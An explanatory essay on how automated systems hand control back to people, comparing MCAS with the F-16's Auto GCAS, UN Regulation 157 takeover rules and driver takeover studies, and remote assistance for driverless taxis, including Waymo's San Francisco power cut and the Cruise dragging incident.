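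Software in the flight controls checks that the other components are working properly before it allows a recovery. The part that moves the controls runs on computers with backups, but some less critical parts have no backups, so they need this check.

The system also has to avoid pulling up during legitimate low flying, or pilots would want to switch it off. A system that misses some collisions but stays on can save more lives than a more protective one that pilots disable. The development team decided early on that it had to be "nuisance free", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

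This system requires less of the pilot than the feedback and deactivation rules in other fields would suggest. It runs in the background and starts a recovery without any action by the pilot. It is designed to notify the pilot when a recovery begins. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, confirms on Defence Blog that the pilot can override the system.

That override has to be harder to trigger than it would be on an airliner. A pilot who has passed out may still be pressing on the stick, so the flight controls must at times be able to cancel the pilot's commands, and the override should require an action that an unconscious person is unlikely to perform. The override is mainly useful when the system starts a recovery that isn't needed, because in a genuine recovery the pilot would have almost no time to judge whether the system was right.

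### The record of Auto GCAS

The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in autumn 2014. By then, according to Air Combat Command, testers had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground.

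The number of Auto GCAS saves is more convincing than most such counts. With most safety devices, nobody knows whether an accident would have happened without them. Auto GCAS activates only when the pilot has almost no time left, so an activation in a real emergency is strong evidence of a save. But the count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used to calculate how often the system works in service.

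The F-16 system has known gaps. Griffin and colleagues claim that it would have prevented every past F-16 accident of this type, but their claim covers only flights with the landing gear up, which excludes landings. AFRL notes that the system also depends on satellite positioning and a terrain map. It cannot avoid a mast or building that is missing from the map. The pilot has no protection whenever the system inhibits itself.

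The F-35 also received the system, in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to two of its own aircraft types.

### Which differences mattered

| | MCAS as first delivered | Auto GCAS on the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When one sensor shows a high angle of attack | When an immediate recovery is the only way to clear the ground |
| If its data are doubtful | It acted on a false reading from one sensor | It becomes inactive |
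| How long it acts | It repeats after each correction by the pilots | It makes one recovery and returns control |
| What the pilot must do if it is wrong | Recognise the fault among several alerts, use the cutout switches and trim by hand | Override it, or take control back after the recovery |

Checking the sensor data probably mattered most, because MCAS would not have acted on any of the three flights if it had become inactive when its sensors disagreed. Waiting until the last moment would not have been enough on its own, because a false reading can also cause a system to miscalculate that moment.

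MCAS also moved the stabilizer repeatedly. Every crew countered at least part of the first movement, and the Lion Air crew that crashed kept countering the later ones for minutes before losing control of the aircraft. A limit on the number of movements might have saved them even with the faulty sensor.

Auto GCAS also requires less of pilots than MCAS did. It requires nothing from them when it works and very little when it inhibits itself. MCAS required little when it worked, but when it failed, pilots had to diagnose the problem quickly and correctly, which is the job that Bainbridge thought automation leaves people least prepared to do.

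Engineers took 25 years to develop an F-16 system that requires so little of pilots, starting with an experimental version that could measure only the ground directly below the aircraft. The two systems' records are also different kinds of evidence, because investigators examined MCAS after two disasters, while the Air Force publicises Auto GCAS for its successes. Comparing the 346 deaths in the MCAS crashes with the 12 pilots saved by Auto GCAS would therefore be a poor way to judge the two designs, and the argument for one over the other rests on how each system works.

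### What does not carry over to airliners

The last-moment rule could not simply have been applied to MCAS. Boeing wanted MCAS to change how the aircraft handled as the angle of attack rose, so it had to act before an emergency developed. The rule suits systems whose only purpose is to prevent a specific disaster. The F-16 system also becomes inactive in cases of doubt, which is easier to apply to MCAS because an airliner can fly without it. For example, the earlier Lion Air crew completed their flight with the stabilizer's motor disconnected.

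Airliners could also have a version of Auto GCAS. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, argues that the idea deserves serious consideration and reports that engineers see no reason why it could not work. The benefit would probably be smaller than on the F-16, since an airliner has two pilots, who rarely fly low on purpose or turn tightly enough to lose consciousness.

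An airliner would have to recover more gently, because it is not built to pull 5 g and its passengers may not be wearing seat belts. At 2 g, only about 1 g is left after gravity, so an aircraft in the same 30-degree dive would need about 980 metres to recover instead of 340. An airliner would hardly ever dive that steeply, but a gentler pull-up takes more height at any angle. The system would therefore have to take over higher above the ground, where it is more likely to interrupt a crew descending normally towards an airport among mountains. Pulling harder would reduce those interruptions, but could injure people in the cabin each time the system took over by mistake.

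## Cars that hand control back to the driver

Pilots are expected to monitor the automation while it flies, but cars with Level 3 automation let the driver read or watch a film until the system reaches its limits and alerts them to take over. At Level 2, a form of supervised autonomy, the car also steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for an alert.

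The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a Level 3 car should hand control back to the driver. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

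### Switching the system on

The system must be off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate act by the driver can activate it. Even then, it may activate only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must also have passed its self-check, have no fault that affects its operation and have a working data recorder. The road and the weather must be suitable. If any of these conditions later fails, the car normally has to immediately ask the driver to take over.

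The American weapons directive relies on trained operators to follow clear activation procedures. Regulation 157 instead requires the car to check the conditions, which is sensible for a product that anyone with a driving licence can use.

The car may treat a driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, ask them to take over. If a driver falls asleep just after showing both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to give the warning and another 15 to make the request, and it must then wait at least ten more before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h it covers almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. A car that detects closed eyes could react sooner. The delay is tolerable only because the car is still driving itself, whereas a Level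 2 car would have no one supervising it.

### Showing the status and switching off

While the system is active, the car must show a symbol for it and a second indication that the driver can see without looking away from the road, such as lights on the rim of the steering wheel. If the system does not activate when the driver presses the button, the car must show that too. Otherwise the driver could assume that the car was steering and let go of the wheel.

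When the system switches off, the symbol disappears. Sarter and Woods found that pilots were poor at noticing when something vanished from a display. The regulation addresses this by also requiring a sound, unless the car has already sounded one when asking the driver to take over. The car also can't switch automatically to a lesser function that keeps steering or controlling its speed, though emergency braking stays on. A driver who has just deactivated lane keeping therefore doesn't have to work out how much of the driving the car is still doing.

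The off switch must be visible whenever the system is active, but an accidental touch must not trigger it. The regulation suggests a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off, for instance by checking that they are holding the wheel. These precautions make deactivation slightly slower than pressing an emergency stop button in a factory, but an extra second's delay is less dangerous than a car suddenly ceasing to steer itself at speed.

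Drivers can also override the system by steering or braking. Turning the wheel with enough force for long enough overrides the steering, and the threshold depends partly on whether the driver appears attentive. Braking harder than the system does overrides its speed control. If the driver is holding the wheel, either action switches the system off. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over, so pressing the brake by accident doesn't leave the car unsteered.

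The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system "at any time", but its detailed rules allow exceptions. The car may weaken or suppress an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. This protects a driver who wakes up and suddenly steers towards another lane. But a false detection could also stop a driver from steering correctly, just as a false sensor reading caused MCAS to work against the pilots of the 737 MAX. The regulation requires the car to record each time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input, so investigators can identify these interventions afterwards.

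### The ten-second request

When the system needs the driver, it follows a timed sequence.

1. The car shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both. It also suspends films and other distractions on its built-in screens, and keeps driving.
2. Within four seconds it must make the warning stronger and include one that the driver can feel.
3. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car starts a stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and normally aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
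4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car can't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next time they start the car.

After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. Otherwise, the driver has at least ten seconds to take over, and the car travels a long way in that time.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
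| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | about 200 m | about 525 m |
| Minimum forward range of the sensors | 46 m | 150 m |

If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over control, for example because its motorway exit is coming up, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, it must ask at least 525 metres before the exit.

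A car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects a broken-down lorry 150 metres ahead would reach it in just over four seconds, so it can't give the driver ten seconds' notice. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to stop for a stationary vehicle by itself, at any speed at which it may operate. The minimum sensor ranges are based on braking at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 130 metres, which leaves some distance for the system to react.

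A timed handover is therefore useful only if the car handles fast hazards itself, keeps driving safely while it waits for the driver, and can enter a safe state if the driver doesn't respond. It doesn't help if the system fails as it issues the request, because the system can then do none of these things.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports how late cars requested a takeover in track situations that exceeded what their steering systems could handle. One car issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. These requests would count as status feedback, but few drivers could have acted on them in time.

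Stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous, because a driver behind could notice the stationary car too late and hit it. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre to try to reach a hard shoulder. Slower systems are allowed to stop in their lane, which is less dangerous in a traffic jam.

### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. *Eureka's takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the drivers were aged 20 to 52, that the simulated speed was 70 mph (113 km/h), and that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. Those reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

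The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to respond, but nobody was under pressure to hurry, so the same driver might have met a ten-second limit. Still, an unhurried driver may respond that slowly to a request that doesn't seem urgent. In a car following Regulation 157 at 130 km/h, that response could come more than six seconds after the car had stopped.

A much larger analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), found a shorter average. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation and range describe differences between group means, so they understate how much individual drivers vary.

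Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies. Drivers holding a device took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who were not. Drivers were about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most of the studies tested each participant more than once, so the average may understate how long an owner would take after months without an urgent request. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though few studies made that comparison. This difference supports Regulation 157's rule that a request can't be visual only.

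Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time, by an average of 1.35 seconds. They may use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover can be better than a fast one. Some studies in the analysis found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers should get to take back control. The suggested times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In the examples with enough data, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to start steering or braking, and the suggested times left them another six seconds to complete the manoeuvre. The total is almost nine seconds, so the ten seconds in Regulation 157 is reasonable for a typical driver who is awake, but would be optimistic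 for one who is asleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, people woken in a simulator had 30 seconds to take over after their seat backs were raised.

Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers get more time than they need, but worse when the request comes unnecessarily early, partly because drivers may treat it as a false alarm. They propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. That could help someone holding a phone, but a driver whom the car mistook for a fast one would get the least time. A fixed minimum of ten seconds, with more for drivers who seem to need it, would avoid this.

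### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A manufacturer that chooses between two warning designs by their mean response times could choose the more dangerous one. Suppose drivers have ten seconds to respond. With the first design, 95 out of 100 drivers take three seconds and the other five take 20, so the mean is 3.85 seconds but five drivers miss the limit. With the second, all 100 drivers take six seconds, so the mean is longer but nobody misses the limit.

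Real takeover times have a similar shape. Liang and colleagues report that most are fairly short, with a long tail of slow ones, so a time budget based on the mean will be too short for a substantial number of people. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, that are too rare to appear in an ordinary experiment. Some studies also leave out participants who never respond, because they have no takeover time to average, so the results exclude the people who matter most for safety.

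For drivers who don't respond to a request to take over, the car's automatic stop matters more than any improvement to the warning. If a hypothetical fleet made a million requests a year and one in 1,000 went unanswered, there would be 1,000 automatic stops a year. Regulators should therefore test how safely a car stops in traffic at least as carefully as how quickly its drivers respond.

Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used simulators, where a collision hurts nobody. Drivers on a real road might respond faster because they are in danger, or slower because they have used the system for months without a problem. The experiments are better evidence of which conditions delay a driver's response than of how many seconds a particular driver will need to take over.

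### Hands on the wheel

A driver can take hold of the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of takeover with 118 people in a simulator. Each participant read a text for about six minutes while the car drove at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the takeover request.

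Participants could regain control by turning the wheel, pressing a pedal or pushing a button. Of the 113 participants the researchers analysed, 50 hit another vehicle, most often the first of the faster cars. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to mark on a picture which vehicles had been around them and how fast each was going, and those who had crashed scored lower.

The 44 per cent crash rate isn't an estimate for real roads, because the researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study, and a car that met Regulation 157 would have had to brake for the obstacle itself. The difference in awareness was modest, and the drivers answered after they knew whether they had crashed. Still, a sensor that checked only for hands on the wheel would have counted many of these failures as successful takeovers.

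Under Regulation 157, taking hold of the wheel during a request to take over ends automated driving only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Automated driving therefore continues if the driver grabs the wheel while still reading. But a driver can look at a mirror without noticing how fast a car is approaching, and no eye tracker can reliably detect this from the direction of a glance. Giving the driver time to look around while the car is still driving safely is better protection.

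Evidence from real roads suggests that danger often continues to grow after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars and examines 2,031 in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

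This result shows why a car shouldn't treat deactivation as the end of the handover. Regulation 157 keeps emergency braking active, possibly for that reason. The result doesn't show that taking over caused the danger, because a gap that was already shrinking would probably have kept shrinking for a moment whoever was driving. Many recordings also came from volunteers using openpilot, driver assistance software that people install themselves, and these drivers may be unusually interested in the technology.

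### Tesla Autopilot and the problem of checking attention

Level 2 cars depend on the driver paying attention before anything goes wrong, because they have no ten-second request to take over. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, long relied on detecting a light force on the steering wheel to check that the driver was engaged. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated crashes involving Autopilot, including collisions with parked emergency vehicles, and found that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it.

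Part of the problem was that drivers could switch on Autopilot's steering function on roads other than the motorways Tesla intended it for. Regulation 157 would have required the car to prevent this. NHTSA also identified crashes in which the driver accidentally disengaged the steering function and the car then left the road. The regulation's rules on double presses and holding the wheel are meant to prevent such accidental disengagement.

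In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. It sent them a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers who used the steering function away from motorways, and suspended the function for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. After the update, the car still steered and the driver was still expected to notice its mistakes.

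NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the remedy was good enough. It had received reports of crashes involving cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

A fair test of a recall remedy would compare crash rates before and after the update for similar drivers on similar roads. Crashes after a recall don't prove that the remedy failed, since no alert will prevent all of them. The opt-in is a clearer weakness, because the drivers who most need a check on their attention may be the least likely to choose one. A suspension at least gives a persistent offender a reason to change, which another warning sound may not.

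### The new global rules and the cars on sale

UN rules now go well beyond motorway lane keeping. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved a framework for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) says the forum adopted two regulations, and calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. One is for approving vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. The other is a global technical regulation. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that the framework includes vehicles with no driver to fall back on.

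A regulation comes into force some time after it is adopted. Regulation 157 was adopted in June 2020 and came into force seven months later, in January 2021. On the same timetable, the new regulation would come into force in January 2027.

The new framework relies on a safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument, with evidence, that its system is safe. *GlobalAutoRegs' ADS* summarises the technical regulation as requiring manufacturers to manage safety throughout their organisation, test on computers, tracks and real roads, and monitor vehicles after sale. For a car that still needs a driver at times, a convincing safety case would have to show that the driver has enough time to take over and can tell whether the car is driving itself.

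This approach can suit many more vehicles than a rule written for motorway lane keeping. A city car approaching a closed street at 30 km/h may need a different handover from a car doing 130 km/h on a motorway. But a fixed limit is easier to check. An inspector can time ten seconds with a stopwatch, whereas judging a manufacturer's evidence about its slowest drivers takes expertise and access to the data. Monitoring after sale could help if manufacturers have to report both crashes and handover requests that drivers answered late or not at all.

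Carmakers have become less keen on Level 3. Mercedes was the first German luxury brand to offer it but has since stepped back, according to icar's *מרצדס מסבירה מדוע ההבטחה לנהיגה אוטונומית הקדימה את זמנה* (2026) ("Mercedes explains why the promise of autonomous driving was ahead of its time"). Its latest announcement is for a supervised system that will let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h but require them always to be ready to take over, as Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*. The system reaches Germany at the end of 2026 and the whole of the United States during 2027. BMW is also extending its Level 2 system to city and country roads, starting in Germany in 2027, as Chilton (2026) reports in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*.

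Level 2 is easier for manufacturers to offer because the car doesn't have to manage every situation until the driver responds. But it is harder for drivers in one respect, because they have to recognise a problem without a request to take over or ten seconds of safe driving while they look around. When driving is hands-free, the car also can't use the steering wheel to check whether the driver is paying attention, so it has to rely on other signs, such as where the driver is looking.

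## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff for help

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take back control, so when its software cannot determine with confidence what to do, it sends a question to a person in an office. The industry calls this remote assistance. The taxi still controls its own steering and braking while it waits for an answer.

### Advice and remote driving

California's rules distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

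Suppose a taxi stops behind a delivery van in a narrow street and can't determine whether the van is parked or waiting to move. It sends a question and its camera images to a remote assistant, who answers that the van is parked or suggests a path around it. The taxi checks the suggestion against its sensor data and may follow, delay or reject it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

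Communication delays matter much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Sending a picture to an overseas office and getting a reply would therefore take about half a second, plus the person's reaction time. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that half second alone. A remote assistant can work with the delay because the car avoids collisions by itself.

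Companies differ on whether remote staff may ever drive the vehicle. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot. Tesla told Markey that it allows remote driving as a last resort. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

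The companies also told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, casts doubt on this by citing an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Although a car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, it is less able to recognise a wrong answer to a question it asked because it couldn't judge the situation itself.

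### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

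Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. A car that asked for confirmation waited until someone answered. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

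Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. These stops added up to at least 53 hours. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that staff may not always have needed to help.

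*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency management departments, gives the city's account. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another Waymo car at the burning substation so that more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

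Waymo's and the city's accounts both have gaps. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city counted at least four. The city believes its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, and it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Knowing how long each stop lasted and where it happened would help to settle this, but Waymo treats those details as confidential.

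Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension kept new passengers out of the cars, but the company still had to get the cars off the streets, where even empty ones could block an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some taxis were blocking one another. Staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

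Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The cars waited as Waymo had designed them to, but the design itself relied on someone always being free to answer.

### How a fleet overwhelms its staff

The number of people that requests keep busy is easy to estimate:

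people kept busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

Suppose a company has 1,000 taxis on the road, each taxi makes one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Answering them keeps about eight people busy. If a power cut raises the rate to twelve requests an hour per taxi, the company needs 100 people. It also needs some spare staff on an ordinary day, because requests don't arrive at even intervals.

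If only 20 people are on duty during the power cut, they can answer 2,400 requests an hour, or one per taxi every 25 minutes. If each taxi drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs help again, it spends the other 20 minutes waiting. At any moment, about 800 of the 1,000 taxis are therefore standing still.

On an ordinary day, taxis ask for help with largely unrelated problems, such as a parked van or roadworks. A power cut makes hundreds of taxis ask the same question at once, which creates a queue. Software agents that ask a person to approve their actions can create a similar queue.

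Real staffing figures are scarce. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle up to 2.8 requests an hour from each vehicle in the fleet.

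The ratio of remote staff to vehicles in operation therefore means little without the rate of requests, and all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to give the ratio.

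The total number of dark signals doesn't explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have taken 58 hours of staff time, or about five people working the 11 hours from noon. The requests must have come close together, as Waymo says they did, or taken much longer to answer. A company that plans its staffing from daily averages would miss both problems.

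### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests for help. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark signals with fewer checks. The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals, so that it can respond sooner.

One decision about a region replaces hundreds of identical answers, which makes better use of people than hiring 100 assistants and leaving most of them idle on ordinary days. But a mistake in that decision affects every car in the region, and a car that no longer asks for confirmation has to judge by itself whether the other drivers at a junction will give way.

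The remedy also applies only to failed traffic lights. After an earthquake, the cars might instead ask about rubble, crowds or closed bridges. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, described a more general method in its own letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer taxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. This could limit a backlog whatever its cause, although taxis already on the road would still need somewhere to go.

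San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to write emergency plans that reflect the size of their fleets and to test those plans with the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. The city has the stronger case, because a plan for moving hundreds of stationary cars would be useful in many emergencies, including ones nobody anticipated.

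Cars also need a safer option than waiting when remote staff don't answer. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the motorway. A taxi waiting at a junction could clear the junction and park after a set time, although moving without human confirmation can also cause harm.

### When pulling over is the wrong response

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. According to the recall notice Cruise filed with NHTSA the following month, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which made the car try to move out of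 traffic.

Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a minor collision. California's rules define a "minimal risk condition", their term for a safe state, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't cover the risk to someone trapped under the car, or to a patient whose ambulance can't get past. The Cruise taxi had already stopped after the first impact, and staying there would have been much safer for the woman.

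Remote staff could have done very little once the taxi began to move again. If it sped up steadily to 7 mph, it covered the six metres in about four seconds. In that time, someone would have had to receive an alert, understand the images and send a command to stop. Outward-facing cameras may fail to show a person underneath a car. Remote staff could have helped only if the car had stayed still until someone had checked for a trapped person, either through its cameras and microphones or by asking people at the scene.

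Long waits for human confirmation blocked roads during the power cut, but waiting would have been the right choice here. How a car should respond to uncertainty depends on what it is unsure about. A car that may have hit a person should stay where it is unless it has good evidence that moving is safe, while a car that is only unsure about a dark traffic light should try not to block the junction.

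According to Waymo's letter to Markey, when one of its cars crashes, an alert should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but the company designed the cars to pull over "with or without this confirmation". The letter doesn't explain how a car would check for someone trapped underneath it, and a fast alert does little to help with that if the car doesn't wait for a reply.

### What emergency crews and passengers can do

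When a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. A representative may then be able to move the car remotely or release it so a firefighter can move it. Every step after the hand signals depends on reaching the company, and in December 2025 fire crews needed the company's help at the same time as the cars did.

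California has since set time limits. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* includes these requirements for driverless cars from 1 July 2026:

- Someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.
- Emergency crews near the vehicle must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.
- Remote staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
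- When officials send an electronic message closing off an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

The 53-minute call would have broken the first rule. Meeting that rule need not be expensive. The 31 calls to Waymo's hotline took two hours and 36 minutes, including time on hold, and were spread over about five hours. Two or three people reserved for those calls could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly, even with hundreds of cars waiting in the other queue.

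The limits cover communication, but an emergency crew needs the car to move. A company could answer in five seconds and still take 20 minutes to clear the road. The two-minute rule covers the instruction to the fleet, which a car stuck behind another car can't follow. The wording on remote staff is also loose. It lists three abilities joined by "or", so a company could argue that being able to immobilise a car is enough, which would not help an ambulance trying to get past.

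A manual override would let crews act without waiting for the company. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to override systems among the new requirements, but only for vehicles that have one. Police and firefighters must be able to use the system to immobilise or move the vehicle, and the company must train them.

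Companies must also give first responders a plan that explains how to tell whether a car is in autonomous mode, how to switch that mode off and how to check that it is off. A firefighter who is about to reach under a car needs the last step to know whether the car might start moving again.

Passengers have much less control. Under California's definition, a passenger may summon a vehicle or enter a destination but has no role in operating it. The company must provide a way for passengers and remote staff to talk. If a car can't proceed, Waymo advises passengers to stay seated with their belts on, but they may get out if they judge it best. Passengers can ask for help through the car's screen or the app, and staff contact them if the software detects an interrupted trip.

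### Keeping strangers away from the controls

If anyone could open a stationary taxi and drive it away, firefighters could clear a road in seconds, but a thief could steal the car, perhaps with a passenger inside. Even a stop button on the outside would be risky, because a stranger could use it to trap a passenger who was trying to get away. A factory can put its emergency stop within everyone's reach because an unnecessary stop there usually causes only a delay.

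Remote staff can reduce this risk by checking the cameras for a fire engine or a uniform before they release the car. This works only if the company answers and the connection holds. The December power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios, and an earthquake could disrupt them much more. Crews therefore need a method that works without a connection, at least as a backup.

A secret code would be easy to distribute, but Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025, and a code known to that many people would probably leak. Keys kept in fire engines and police cars would be easier to count and replace. The override could also limit the car's speed. Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving would be fast enough to clear a lane but too slow to be much use to someone trying to escape in the car.

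Another option is to let crews move the car without driving it. An analysis from the California Assembly describes proposed rules under which trained people, including tow operators, could disable a vehicle, turn it off or put it in neutral. Several firefighters can push a car in neutral out of the way, but a thief working alone would not get far. This wouldn't help on a steep hill, where a car in neutral could roll away, or when someone is trapped underneath and the crew has to lift the car.

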